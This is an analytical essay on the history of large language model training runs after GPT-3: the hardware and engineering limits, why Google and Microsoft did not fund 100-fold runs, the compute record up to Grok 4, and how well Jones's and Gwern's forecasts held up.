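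*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes Meta's attempt to reproduce GPT-3 by training OPT-175B on 992 A100s over two months. Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts, in which engineers paused the run, tested the servers, removed the faulty ones and resumed from a checkpoint. The team estimated that hardware failures also caused 70 or more automatic restarts. In all, they removed over 100 servers, nearly as many as the run used at any one time.

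Besides hardware failures, the engineers had to deal with unstable training. The model's loss sometimes shot up instead of falling, and they had to return to an earlier checkpoint and lower the learning rate. At one point they switched to a different training algorithm, saw progress stall, and switched back.

Meta also released a 114-page logbook kept by the engineers on call. *OPT-175B*, a summary of the run, estimates that the machine was doing useful work only 52 to 59 per cent of the time between November 2021 and January 2022. The estimate divides the total computing by the highest speed Meta reported, so the lost time includes slow running as well as stoppages. About 33 days of computing took around two months, on a machine a tenth the size of the one OpenAI had used for GPT-3.

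Later teams had fewer interruptions per chip. According to the 2024 survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures*, Meta's Llama 3 run had 466 interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 of Nvidia's newer H100 chips. Per chip, that is about a third of the OPT run's restart rate. A 24,000-chip machine would run for 34 minutes between stoppages at OPT's rate, and for about two hours at Llama 3's. If each stoppage lasted half an hour, the machine would lose nearly half its time at OPT's rate and about a fifth at Llama 3's.

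Buying the newest chips in 2020 might have made this worse. The survey links high error rates in the A100 and H100 partly to rapid development and rushed delivery. The developers of Falcon-180B, which ran on 4,096 A100s, traced most of their hardware failures to faulty chips with corrupted memory. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) explains that some of these chips produced invalid numbers without giving an error message, so the developers had to write their own tests to find them. They rented the machines from a cloud company and got a new, anonymous selection of servers after each restart, so they couldn't keep a list of the bad ones.

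### What money could have bought within months

A rich company could have bought the chips, servers and network switches for one 100-fold run within months. Power was a smaller problem. At Nvidia's rated 400 watts each, 24,000 A100s draw just under 10 megawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment.

Software and reliability work needed more time. A company could hire engineers, but few people had experience with runs of this kind, and many faults appear only after a large machine has run for weeks. OpenAI had at least shown that 10,000 chips could train one model, and the main methods for splitting a model across chips existed in some form before 2021. The remaining engineering was hard, but it did not require a scientific breakthrough.

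A well-funded team that started in July 2020 could probably have completed a run 10 to 20 times larger than GPT-3's during 2021. A 100-fold run would more likely have finished in 2022. To meet Jones's outer limit of January 2022, the team would have had to begin the final run by September 2021. If little went wrong, it could have installed the machine, written the software and practised on smaller models in those 14 months.

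This estimate could easily be off by a year in either direction. Companies publish their methods late, if at all, and Google or OpenAI may have had better software in 2020 than outsiders knew. On the other hand, the published runs up to 2022 used far fewer than 24,000 chips, and a first attempt at that size might have failed.

A 1,000-fold run could not have been carried out in 2020. Finishing one in four months would have taken 240,000 A100s. At $15,000 each, they would have cost as much as Nvidia was then making from nine months of data-centre chip sales.

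## Testimony and internal documents: why the companies did not spend

Google could afford a 100-fold run and could probably have completed one with a year or two of engineering. A reader of *Are we in an AI overhang?* asked why it hadn't, and wondered whether it had trained such a model in secret, since a company close to human-level AI would have good reasons not to tell anyone. Gwern thought no such model existed and gave a different reason why each laboratory hadn't trained one. Several of the people involved have since described what happened, and two lawsuits have made some of Microsoft's internal emails public.

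### Gwern's explanation, laboratory by laboratory

Google's parent company had two AI laboratories in 2020: Google Brain, a research group inside Google, and DeepMind in London. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern called Google Brain "entirely too practical and short-term focused" for expensive speculation. Google Brain had built GShard, a very large model that uses only a fraction of its parameters at a time, but Gwern thought it did so mostly because a similar model might be useful in Google Translate.

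Gwern believed that DeepMind held a "weak scaling hypothesis". Its leaders expected to reach human-level AI by reproducing the mammalian brain one module at a time. The modules would be large and expensive, but researchers first had to find the right algorithm for each. When DeepMind had a method that worked, as with its game-playing programs, it spent heavily on scaling it up. Otherwise it moved steadily from one set of test problems to the next. Because its funding from Google was secure, DeepMind had no reason to risk all its resources on one project, and Gwern guessed that its plan would take another decade or two.

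OpenAI had less money and far fewer staff than DeepMind. Gwern argues that it could never have beaten DeepMind at DeepMind's own approach, so it bet that simple methods would work at a large enough scale. If the bet failed, OpenAI would be an also-ran, but it would have been one without the bet too. This part of Gwern's explanation is about incentives as much as belief. Even if DeepMind's leaders had thought scaling just as likely to work, they had more to lose by dropping everything else for it.

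Gwern dismissed Facebook's laboratory as uninterested. He was unsure about Chinese companies, but suspected they neglected general research because surveillance and online shopping were so profitable. He had no inside information and based his judgments on the organisations' papers, interviews and researchers' tweets.

### The view that everyone already knew

In August 2020 another commenter on LessWrong argued that these differences in philosophy hardly mattered, because every company could see that bigger models were better and could justify spending $5 million without a theory of intelligence. Nvidia had trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters almost as an afterthought, and Microsoft seemed to have built Turing-NLG, with 17 billion, mainly to test some software. The commenter expected companies to keep enlarging their models for ordinary commercial reasons, one paper at a time, and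 to trail OpenAI by a few years at most. A reader commenting on Jones's post similarly pointed out that Google Brain had needed only half a year to produce T5, a model about eight times the size of GPT-2. That reader would not have been surprised by a trillion-parameter model before the end of 2020.

Gwern replied that a few years could decide who got there first. He suggested that research on scaling happens only when

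resources × fanaticism > a constant

although he wrote the inequality the wrong way round, as another reader noticed. In his view, so few researchers were fanatical about neural networks that AlexNet had to wait for cheap hardware. The first commenter answered that it is hard to be fanatical without results, and that AI now had plenty of them.

Gwern's formula is hard to reconcile with his own explanation. Google had far more resources than OpenAI, so under the formula a little fanaticism should have been enough. The formula fits Google only if "resources" means what the believers control, which in a large company can be very little.

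### Google had believers, but they did not control the chips

Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, was arguing for much larger language models by 2018. In *Hot Chips Keynote*, Shazeer (2025) showed chip designers his 2018 slides, which listed three reasons people kept language models small (generalisation, speed and memory) and a reply to each. If a large model failed to generalise, the reply was "Your training set is too small", and the web had trillions of words to add. If training was slow, the reply was "Your computer is too slow". If the model didn't fit in memory, Mesh-TensorFlow software could split it across many chips.

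Shazeer had also calculated that one TPU, rented at $1.35 an hour, could train a billion-parameter model on a billion tokens in a day. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens in a week would take a machine 1,000 times faster. His next slide read "So build a supercomputer". The run he described would have needed 6 × 10²² operations, about a fifth of GPT-3's training compute. At the price on his slide, renting 1,000 TPUs for a week would have cost about $230,000.

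He also showed results from models his team had trained on Wikipedia and prompted to write an article on Abraham Lincoln. The article from a model with 33 million parameters called Lincoln a "voodoo activist". The one from a model with 5 billion, more than three times the size of GPT-2, described a lawyer and president assassinated in April 1865, but it got his birthplace wrong and wrongly called him the 19th president. He followed the old slides with a new one that read "I Told You So".

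The slides do not show whether any executive saw the argument in 2018, or how much computing Shazeer asked for. But they do show that someone at Google had the conviction that Gwern thought the company lacked. At least one other, more senior person there had it too. Jeff Dean, now Google's chief scientist, wrote his undergraduate thesis in 1990 on training neural networks across many processors, and had been pushing for larger networks at Google since 2011.

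David Luan, who led engineering at OpenAI and later ran Google's work on large language models for about a year, has explained why their conviction wasn't enough. In Latent Space's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, a 2024 podcast interview, he recalls waking up anxious every day while OpenAI was scaling up GPT-3, because he assumed that Shazeer was building the same thing with more chips. When he got to Google, he learned that nobody there had been able to gather enough chips. Google Brain gave its researchers credits to spend on chips in an internal market. To run a giant job, a researcher had to persuade, in Luan's words, "like 19 or 20 of your colleagues not to do work".

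Luan did not say how large a giant job was. Suppose 20 people's credits bought 1,024 TPUs for a month, the size of the largest Google runs that Patterson and colleagues examined. Training GPT-3 on the same chips would then have taken about 50 people's credits, and a run 100 times the size of GPT-3's would have taken about 5,000 people's. A market like this can support many medium-sized projects but is very unlikely to produce one enormous run.

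Luan also blamed the way Google organised research, in which a few friends would typically write a paper together. At OpenAI, managers picked a few large projects, moved people and chips to whichever was working, and didn't insist on new ideas. The GPT-2 paper described its model so briefly that Luan and his colleague Alec Radford expected established researchers to complain that it contained nothing new. Luan believes that if Google had given Shazeer half of its TPUs, "they would have destroyed us".

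Luan is not a neutral witness, since he credits OpenAI's success to a management style he had promoted there. He also joined Google only after GPT-3, so his explanation of the earlier years is partly inference. But in a 2026 interview, Latent Space's *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*, Dean said he would "somewhat agree" with it, though he might have been expected to defend Google. Dean had once written a one-page memo calling it stupid to divide Google's computing and its best people among separate projects. Google Brain had its own language models and models that also handled images, while DeepMind had Chinchilla and others. The memo led to Gemini, a single joint project. Since Chinchilla dates from 2022, Google seems to have kept dividing its chips this way for about two years after GPT-3.

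These accounts suggest that Gwern was right about how Google behaved but only partly right about why. Large runs could fail to happen even if Google's leaders had not rejected scaling, because they had left the decision to hundreds of researchers who each controlled a small share of the chips. This also makes a sudden move to large runs less likely. One striking result can quickly change an executive's mind, but merging rival laboratories and taking chips away from their current users takes much longer.

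### Brin's admission

Google co-founder Sergey Brin told an audience at Stanford that the company "for sure messed up" after publishing the transformer paper in 2017 (Brin 2025, *Google Origins and AI Futures*). He said Google hadn't taken the paper seriously enough, "didn't necessarily invest in scaling the compute", and was too scared to offer the technology to the public because "chatbots say dumb things".

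That fear is a separate reason not to spend, because a company might expect a larger model to work and still see little value in building one it was afraid to release. Google risked damaging people's trust in its search engine, while OpenAI had no comparable reputation to lose. Jones's case for the billion-dollar gamble assumed that the company would be willing to sell the result.

Brin was speaking three years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so he knew how the bet on scaling had turned out. He did not say how much Google should have spent, or when. In the same talk he said that better algorithms had contributed more than scaling over the past decade, and compared computing power to the dessert after a main course. His view is closer to the one Gwern attributed to DeepMind in 2020 than to OpenAI's. Brin's regret that Google spent too little doesn't mean he thinks a training run 100 times larger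 would have been a good investment in 2020.

### Microsoft turns OpenAI down, 2017–2018

There is better evidence of what Microsoft's executives thought at the time, because lawyers have filed the executives' emails in court. Most come from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and accuses it of abandoning its charitable purpose with Microsoft's help. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reviewed more than 200 of the documents.

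Microsoft had been selling OpenAI computing at a discount since 2016. According to Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026), OpenAI paid $10 million for $60 million worth. In August 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman asked Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella for much more computing. OpenAI wanted to build a program to beat the best human teams at the video game Dota 2, and Altman thought this would take about $300 million of computing at list prices.

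Jason Zander, an executive at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, told Nadella that the cost "frankly makes it a non-starter". Zander thought Altman and Musk would bring Azure useful publicity, but wrote, "I won't take a complete bath to do it". OpenAI took the project to Google instead.

The sum is close to the $364 million that a 100-fold run would have cost at Jones's price for V100s, so the emails are a rare record of how a company Jones named reacted to a request of that size. Microsoft's executives treated OpenAI as a cloud customer asking for a discount. Nadella couldn't tell what research OpenAI was doing or how it would help Microsoft, although he recognised that OpenAI was pushing AI further than Microsoft's own teams. Harry Shum, who ran Microsoft's AI research, had visited OpenAI a year earlier and seen no sign of an immediate breakthrough. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer,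 complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". By January 2018 the executive handling the account was struggling to find anyone at Microsoft to sponsor a larger deal. A large part of the case for continuing was the risk that OpenAI would move to Amazon and disparage Azure as it left.

Microsoft's refusal is weak evidence about language models. OpenAI made the request for a program to play a video game, before it had released the first GPT and before the scaling curves of 2020 were published. Someone who doubted OpenAI in 2017 could have been persuaded by GPT-3. The emails are better evidence about budgets. Jones compared the price of a run with a company's total spending, but a manager who approves a few hundred million dollars has to take it from a particular division's budget, and Zander was not willing to take the loss.

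GeekWire warns that the exhibits are a partial record, selected to support Musk's case. His lawyers had much more reason to choose emails about money and control than technical discussions of whether larger models would work. Microsoft's researchers may well have had such discussions, though the exhibits show hardly any trace of them.

### Scott changes his mind

On 12 June 2019 Scott sent Nadella and Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates an email, now public with Nadella's reply as *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019). Scott admitted he had been highly dismissive when OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain were competing to build the most impressive game-playing program. "That was a mistake", he wrote. The three labs had since used the machines and software from that work to build language models that Microsoft could not easily copy.

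His example was BERT-large, a Google language model with 340 million parameters. Microsoft already had the design, but it took about six months to train its own version because its infrastructure was not good enough. Google had already had BERT for at least six months when Microsoft began, so it had a year to put the model into products and start on larger ones. Google had just gained ten percentage points on one of the question-answering measures Microsoft used to compare search engines, and Scott thought Gmail's auto-complete was getting "scarily good". Microsoft's deep learning teams were very small, and he warned that even with more resources they would need time to learn to work at scale. He put Microsoft "multiple years behind the competition in terms of ML [machine learning] scale".

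Nadella copied Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, on his reply. He wrote that the email he was answering explained why he wanted the OpenAI deal and why Microsoft would make sure its infrastructure staff delivered. Microsoft and OpenAI announced a $1 billion investment the following month.

This closely matches the reaction Jones predicted. An executive noticed that a competitor could do something his own company couldn't, and a large sum of money followed within weeks. But it happened a year before Jones's post, and the competitor was Google. Microsoft also backed another laboratory instead of ordering a 100-fold run of its own.

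Microsoft could not have trained a model far larger than GPT-3 when it needed six months to train BERT-large, whatever its executives believed. GPT-3 has about 500 times as many parameters as BERT-large. Microsoft did improve quickly, however, and before GPT-3 appeared it had trained Turing-NLG, which was 50 times the size of BERT-large.

Scott compared Google with Microsoft and was struck by "the scale of their ambition", while Gwern compared it with OpenAI and thought its laboratories lacked a vision. The successes in Search and Gmail that worried Scott were the sort of practical work that Gwern thought was distracting Google Brain from larger models. Google was already getting useful results from models hundreds of times smaller than GPT-3, so it had a reasonable business case for using its chips on them.

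*A 2019 email from Microsoft's CTO to CEO Satya Nadella* (Confino, 2024) reports that Scott's email became public through the US Justice Department's antitrust case against Google. The email's exhibit number begins with DX, which usually marks a defendant's exhibit, so Google probably introduced it. Google was accused of shutting out competitors, so it had an interest in showing that Microsoft fell behind through its own neglect. Scott also had a motive to make Microsoft's position sound bad, because he was arguing for an expensive deal. But his account of the six months spent on BERT-large is specific, and Nadella and Gates could easily have checked it. Most of the rest of the email is redacted.

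### From $1 billion to $10 billion

Gates was not convinced and wanted Microsoft "to just do our own", according to Nadella's sworn testimony, as reported by GeekWire. Nadella and Scott went ahead because they had concluded that OpenAI's work on transformers and language models was more promising than the alternatives. Luan remembers flying to Seattle with Altman and OpenAI's finance chief for the final meeting. He had lain awake the night before because he had to demonstrate a slightly enlarged GPT-2 and then let Nadella and Scott type in whatever they liked.

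Microsoft made three large commitments to OpenAI over the next four years.

| Date | Microsoft's commitment | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion, with an option to invest a second billion | Ten months before GPT-3 |
| March 2021 | Up to $2 billion, not disclosed until 2023 | Ten months after GPT-3 |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | Two months after ChatGPT |

A year before Jones's post, Microsoft, one of the three companies Jones named, had committed $1 billion to OpenAI, enough for two 100-fold runs at Lambda's price. That counts against the claim that disbelief was holding rich companies back. Hood's emails suggest that Microsoft also had ordinary commercial motives. She expected that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would make most of its money from the deal by selling cloud computing, and the deal made Microsoft OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier.

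OpenAI believed in scaling more than anyone and now had a rich backer, but at Lambda's price it trained GPT-3 for about half a per cent of the $1 billion, and it would not pay for a second run. OpenAI also needed the money for salaries, experiments and later models, so this may have been simple prudence. But it suggests that even a laboratory with conviction and funding would rather enlarge its models in steps than jump straight to a run 100 times larger.

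Microsoft did not rush to invest more after GPT-3 either. During negotiations in February 2021 over a second investment in OpenAI, Altman assured Microsoft's executives that he wanted to make them "a bunch of money" as quickly as possible. In 2022, according to notes by Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice-president, the goal people at the company mentioned most was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott needed to see that revenue before they could justify investing as much as $10 billion more.

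Revenue of $100 million was 1 per cent of the $10 billion investment, too little to repay it. The revenue mattered to Microsoft as evidence that customers would pay for the models. This is much closer to the pattern Christiano described, in which each profitable model helps to raise money for the next, than to a single leap of faith. But according to GeekWire, Microsoft and OpenAI began negotiating the larger sum in the summer of 2022, while OpenAI was still building ChatGPT.

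Nadella testified in 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. GeekWire's report on his testimony describes an email from April 2022, when Microsoft was preparing for the $10 billion investment, in which he said he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had relied on the young Microsoft for the operating system of its personal computers, and Microsoft went on to dominate the industry. Nadella also testified that Microsoft could not build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, so backing OpenAI had meant taking scarce computing power away from its own AI teams. He said the investment could easily have returned nothing.

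Microsoft was a defendant, so Nadella had an interest in stressing the risks it had taken. But his account matches Scott's email and the engineering evidence. Microsoft had plenty of cash, but few machines that could train a very large model and few people who knew how to run them.

### Who caught up first

In his 2022 research, Cottier estimated that DeepMind had trained a better model than GPT-3 within seven months of GPT-3's publication, and that Google had needed about 18 months. Google had at least as much computing and engineering talent as DeepMind, so he concluded that the difference was how closely each company had been watching the results of scaling. He thought OpenAI had watched most closely, followed by DeepMind and then Google. A former Google engineer told him that the company clearly had the resources to build something like GPT-3 before OpenAI did, but might not have made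 it a priority.

Cottier's findings about DeepMind do not fit Gwern's description very well. Geoffrey Irving, who moved there from OpenAI in October 2019, told Cottier that he and his colleagues started scaling up language models soon afterwards. GPT-3 then gave that work an extra push within the organisation. DeepMind therefore already had a project under way when Gwern gave reasons why it would not attempt one. Irving brought at least part of DeepMind's interest in scaling with him from OpenAI, months before GPT-3 was released.

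Three laboratories are too few to prove much, and Cottier judged their attention partly by how fast they had moved. Google also had other reasons to be slow. The internal market Luan described would have delayed a large run even if everyone at Google Brain had been following OpenAI closely, and Google's older TPUs were poorly suited to such a run. Cottier thought the main obstacle for groups outside the big companies was access to computing.

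Jones and Gwern both partly changed their minds. In a comment under the post nine months after publishing it, Jones admitted to having wrongly assumed that other people would react to GPT-3 in the same way. Jones had dropped everything to work on AI safety after GPT-3, but knew of nobody else who had. Jones still believed that companies could run AI projects on vastly larger budgets, but said that persuading the people who controlled those budgets was "apparently much harder than I thought", and was "not unhappy" about this.

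In 2022, Gwern wrote in the same discussion that DeepMind and Google Brain had both "moved enormously towards scaling" since GPT-3, DeepMind fairly quickly and Google Brain perhaps more slowly. By then he suspected the bigger problem was how the laboratories were run, since they seemed unable to release products and their researchers kept leaving for start-ups.

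## The record of training runs: when models 10, 100 and 1,000 times larger arrived

Companies eventually trained models with 100 and then 1,000 times GPT-3's compute. The table lists the most important runs in order of publication. The developers of Megatron-Turing NLG, Gopher and PaLM published parameter and token counts, which give each model's compute under the rule of six operations per parameter per token. Most later figures come from Epoch AI, which keeps a list of models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations.

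| Model | Developer | Published | Training compute | Multiple of GPT-3 | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.14 × 10²³ | 1 | Parameters and tokens |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | October 2021 | 8.6 × 10²³ | 2.7 | Parameters and tokens |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 5 × 10²³ | 1.6 | Parameters and tokens |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 8 | Parameters and tokens |
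| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 67 | Chips and training time |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 160 | Chips and test scores |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 120 | Parameters and tokens |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 1,500 | Chips and training time |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 200 | Test scores |
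| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | 1,600 | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | Anthropic | 2026 | under 10²⁶ | under 320 | Anthropic's statement |

In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4's training run as the largest known. Elon Musk founded xAI, Grok 4's developer, in 2023, and it is now part of his rocket company SpaceX.

The public record makes the companies look slower than they were, because publication can come long after training. DeepMind had probably finished Gopher by December 2020 but did not disclose it outside the company for another year. Google had probably finished PaLM by about November 2021, five months before announcing it, and OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it.

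### How outsiders estimate undisclosed compute

Since PaLM, most leading developers have stopped publishing the size of their models and training texts. Llama 3.1 is the only later model in the table for which anyone can do the sum directly. For the others, Epoch AI uses whatever the developer has revealed. If it knows roughly how many chips the developer used and for how long, then

compute = number of chips × peak speed of one chip × utilisation × training time

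Epoch AI estimated the figures for GPT-4 and Grok 3 this way. It considers the Grok 3 figure fairly precise, because Musk and xAI said a lot about the machine, and the GPT-4 figure less precise.

Sometimes a model's training compute can only be estimated from its cost. Anthropic indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch AI used that figure to estimate that training took between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, a ninefold range.

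When nothing else indicates how much compute a model used, Epoch AI estimates it from the model's test scores. For each test, it fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of models whose compute it knows, and reads off how much compute the model's score would normally take. It then takes the median across tests. To check the method, its researchers hid the true compute of several models and estimated it from their scores. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the one for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high.

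This method overestimates the compute of any developer that trains more efficiently, because a good score looks like the result of a large run. Epoch AI tried to limit the error by fitting its curves only to fairly efficient models. It declined to estimate the compute of Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro from test scores because training methods had improved too much by the time that model came out.

An estimate may also be too low. Epoch AI inferred from GPT-4.5's scores that it used about three times GPT-4's compute. The essay *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* puts its pretraining compute at ten times GPT-4's, which would make it a 670-fold run instead of a 200-fold one. OpenAI has not confirmed either figure. Both multiples are below 1,000, so the disagreement does not affect which model reached 1,000 first.

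### A trillion parameters on a quarter of the compute

Parameter counts made Jones's forecast seem to be coming true faster than it was. In January 2021, less than six months after the post, Google published Switch Transformer, which had 1.6 trillion parameters, nine times as many as GPT-3. It is a mixture of experts, a network in which a router sends each token to only one of many small sub-networks at a time, so it used about a thousandth of its parameters on any given token. Patterson and colleagues put its training compute at 8.2 × 10²² operations, about a quarter of GPT-3's.

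Llama 3.1 405B has a quarter of Switch Transformer's parameters, but its training took more than 450 times the compute, because the model uses all its parameters on every token and Meta trained it on far more text.

Some readers of Jones's post still made forecasts in terms of parameter counts. One calculated that models with 100 trillion parameters would appear within two to four years if the trend continued. Another replied that the new Chinchilla scaling laws probably made this approach obsolete. The second reader was right. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Gwern predicted that PaLM's 540 billion would be the highest parameter count for a dense model, and Llama 3.1, with 15 times PaLM's compute, is smaller than PaLM. Gwern also criticized the mixture-of-experts models of the time, which he thought developers used partly to "boast to people who don't understand why MoE parameter-counts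 are unimpressive".

Musk still describes xAI's models by their parameter counts. In November 2025 he announced that the company's next model, Grok 5, would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as Grok 3 and Grok 4, and in April 2026 that xAI was also training a model with 10 trillion. According to 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), a Chinese news report, xAI had planned to release Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026 and still had not done so in December. Grok 5 may be the largest run yet, but this can't be determined from the parameter counts because xAI has not disclosed how many parameters the models use for each token or how much text they are trained on.

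### How long it took

The next table shows how long after GPT-3's publication on 28 May 2020, and after Jones's post two months later, each run arrived. The last column shows when a run of the same size would have arrived at the 3.5-month doubling time Jones cited.

| Run | Published | Months after GPT-3 | Months after Jones's post | Months at the 3.5-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 8-fold | April 2022 | 22 | 20 | 11 |
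| GPT-4, 67-fold | March 2023 | 34 | 32 | 21 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 160-fold | December 2023 | 42 | 40 | 26 |
| Grok 3, 1,500-fold | February 2025 | 57 | 55 | 37 |

PaLM was the first run at roughly 10-fold. The 100-fold date is less certain. GPT-4 is close enough to count if the threshold is applied loosely. Gemini Ultra is clearly above 100-fold if Epoch AI's estimate is right, but that estimate could easily be off by a factor of two. The first run that was certainly more than 100-fold is Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released on 23 July 2024, four days short of four years after Jones's post. The 1,000-fold date, set by Grok 3, is firmer, because Epoch AI would have to have overestimated that run by almost half for it to fall short.

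Growth was therefore slower than "months" implied, and much slower than the old doubling trend. If compute had kept doubling every 3.5 months, the largest run would have used 760 times as much as GPT-3 by the time GPT-4 came out. That trend came from a chart OpenAI published in 2018, which ended with AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI later found that AlphaGo Zero and a sister program distort any trend that includes them, because DeepMind used most of their compute to generate training data from simulated games. Jones's baseline was therefore probably too steep from the start.

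A less dramatic forecast of steady growth would have done well. Starting from GPT-3 and assuming that training compute grows fourfold a year, Epoch AI projects 10²⁵ operations for March 2023 and 4 × 10²⁵ for December 2023. Fivefold growth gives 3 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁵. GPT-4 falls between the two March figures, and Gemini Ultra between the two December figures. These growth rates rely partly on hindsight, but data from before GPT-3 gave a range of roughly three to seven times a year, which also includes the actual rate.

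Epoch AI also dates a slowdown in language models to about June 2020, within weeks of GPT-3's publication, though the uncertainty interval runs from April 2019 to December 2021. Until then, the largest language models had grown about twice as fast as large AI models in general, because they started small. With GPT-3 they caught up, and afterwards they grew about fivefold a year, like other large models. This is nearly the opposite of what Jones expected GPT-3 to set off. Epoch AI suggests, without much confidence, that a "compute overhang" existed earlier, between 2010 and 2018, when researchers ran small experiments although much bigger machines were available. In that account, the easy growth ended at around 10²² operations, a thirtieth of GPT-3's compute, because anything larger needed a dedicated cluster.

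Only one company in the record made the kind of leap that Jones described. xAI trained Grok 2, released in August 2024, with about 96 times GPT-3's compute. Six months later it released Grok 3, trained with 15 times as much compute as Grok 2. A rich owner had decided to make the leap, and it took one project cycle. But by then xAI was catching up with competitors who all believed in scaling. Grok 3 used nine times as much compute as Gemini Ultra, which had set the previous record in the table 14 months earlier. At fivefold growth a year, the record would have risen sevenfold in that time anyway.

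The companies look less negligent when compared with what was technically possible. Engineers could probably have managed a run 10 to 20 times GPT-3's size in 2021 and a 100-fold run in 2022. Google seems to have finished an 8-fold run late in 2021, and OpenAI finished a 67-fold one in August 2022. These dates are rough, but they allow for a delay of months rather than many years, at least at OpenAI. Google, which had far more money, took until late 2023 to pass 100-fold.

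### Jones's forecasts

Jones's forecast in *Are we in an AI overhang?* was wrong. It allowed "months" for 100-fold projects, a period that ended in January 2022 at the latest. By then the largest published run was about three times GPT-3's. Meta, which Jones had named alongside Google when it was still called Facebook, was reproducing GPT-3 at its original size. A company might have begun planning a larger model by then, which would technically fulfil the forecast, but no evidence has emerged that Google or Meta was preparing a 100-fold run.

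In April 2021 a reader pointed out that nobody had announced anything near 100 times GPT-3's compute, and asked whether Jones had changed position. Jones replied that the post now seemed "pretty 'shrill', for want of a better adjective", and admitted that reality had "substantially undershot my fears". Jones still saw a substantial chance that someone would reveal a model at 10 times GPT-3's scale within 18 months, but thought one at 100 times very unlikely.

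The second half of the revised forecast was right. Whether the first half was right depends on when the 18 months began, because Jones was restating what "measured in months" had meant in the original post. If they began with the post, they ended in January 2022, when no model had exceeded about threefold. If they began with the reply, they ended in October 2022, and PaLM had arrived by then at 8-fold, which is close enough. In either case, Jones had assigned only a substantial chance, so a near miss is only weak evidence against the forecast. PaLM had probably finished training by the earlier deadline, but Jones had specified that a model would be revealed.

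Jones had also thought it plausible that a successor 1,000 times larger than GPT-3 would be obviously better than people at a wide range of economic activities. Grok 3, the first model of that size, was one of several competent chatbots, so compute on that scale was not enough to produce such a system in early 2025. AI systems have become much more useful since, but developers did not achieve this simply by using GPT-3's training method with 1,000 times the compute, so the record is not really a test of the claim.

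### Gwern's forecasts

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern expected models 100 to 1,000 times larger but gave no date, so Gemini Ultra and Grok 3 confirm the prediction, though they are little evidence of how well he judged timing. His claim about rivals, in the note dated 26 October 2020, is easier to check. He wrote that no model had yet come near GPT-3. This was true of published models, but DeepMind was probably within two months of finishing Gopher.

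Over the next two years, his pessimism proved more accurate than Jones's alarm, though not entirely right. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, OpenAI published no model larger than GPT-3, but Microsoft and Nvidia, DeepMind, and Google scaled up cautiously and did publish larger ones.

The arms race did not begin until 2023. Epoch AI counts two models trained with more than 10²³ operations in 2020 and over 40 released in 2023. In 2020, Gwern's test for an arms race was whether anyone beyond a short list of "usual suspects" would join in. By mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models above 10²⁵ operations, or about 32 times GPT-3's compute, from a dozen developers. Eight of those developers, including Anthropic, ByteDance, Mistral and the Saudi oil company Aramco, were neither OpenAI nor on Gwern's list.

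Gwern reviewed his essay in May 2022, just after PaLM appeared. "The curves have not bent", he wrote, and it was "still May 2020". He noted that researchers who had scoffed at GPT-3 were now calling its results obvious, but he still described scaling as a minority view that most of the field disliked. He expected large companies to keep their best models from the public for fear of embarrassment, leaving start-ups to produce the striking applications.

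In a later annotation, Gwern calls this "the most important wrong prediction". ChatGPT, which OpenAI released that November, was a "Sputnik moment" that panicked the giants into dropping their caution. He doesn't feel bad about the mistake, because nobody inside or outside OpenAI had foreseen how popular a slightly improved model with a convenient web page would be. Another annotation says that the panic led Google's chief executive to merge Google Brain with DeepMind and set them to work on a competitor, and that DeepMind abandoned Gato, a general-purpose model that Gwern had expected to be scaled up.

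Jones's theory of how executives change their minds therefore looks better in 2023 than it did in 2020, although it took a popular product to persuade them, and Jones had thought a research result would be enough. As a result, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, and by about 2.5 times a year afterwards. But the largest training runs kept growing at about the old rate, and companies used many of the new chips to serve customers and run experiments.

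### The best models stopped needing the largest runs

Each new GPT had used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ operations to continue the pattern, over 3,000 times GPT-3's compute. Instead, OpenAI trained it in 2025 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI attributes this to a shift towards post-training, the reinforcement learning and other work that follows pretraining. Its researchers expected OpenAI to return to a larger run for GPT-6 once it had worked out how to expand post-training. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 but has not disclosed its training compute.

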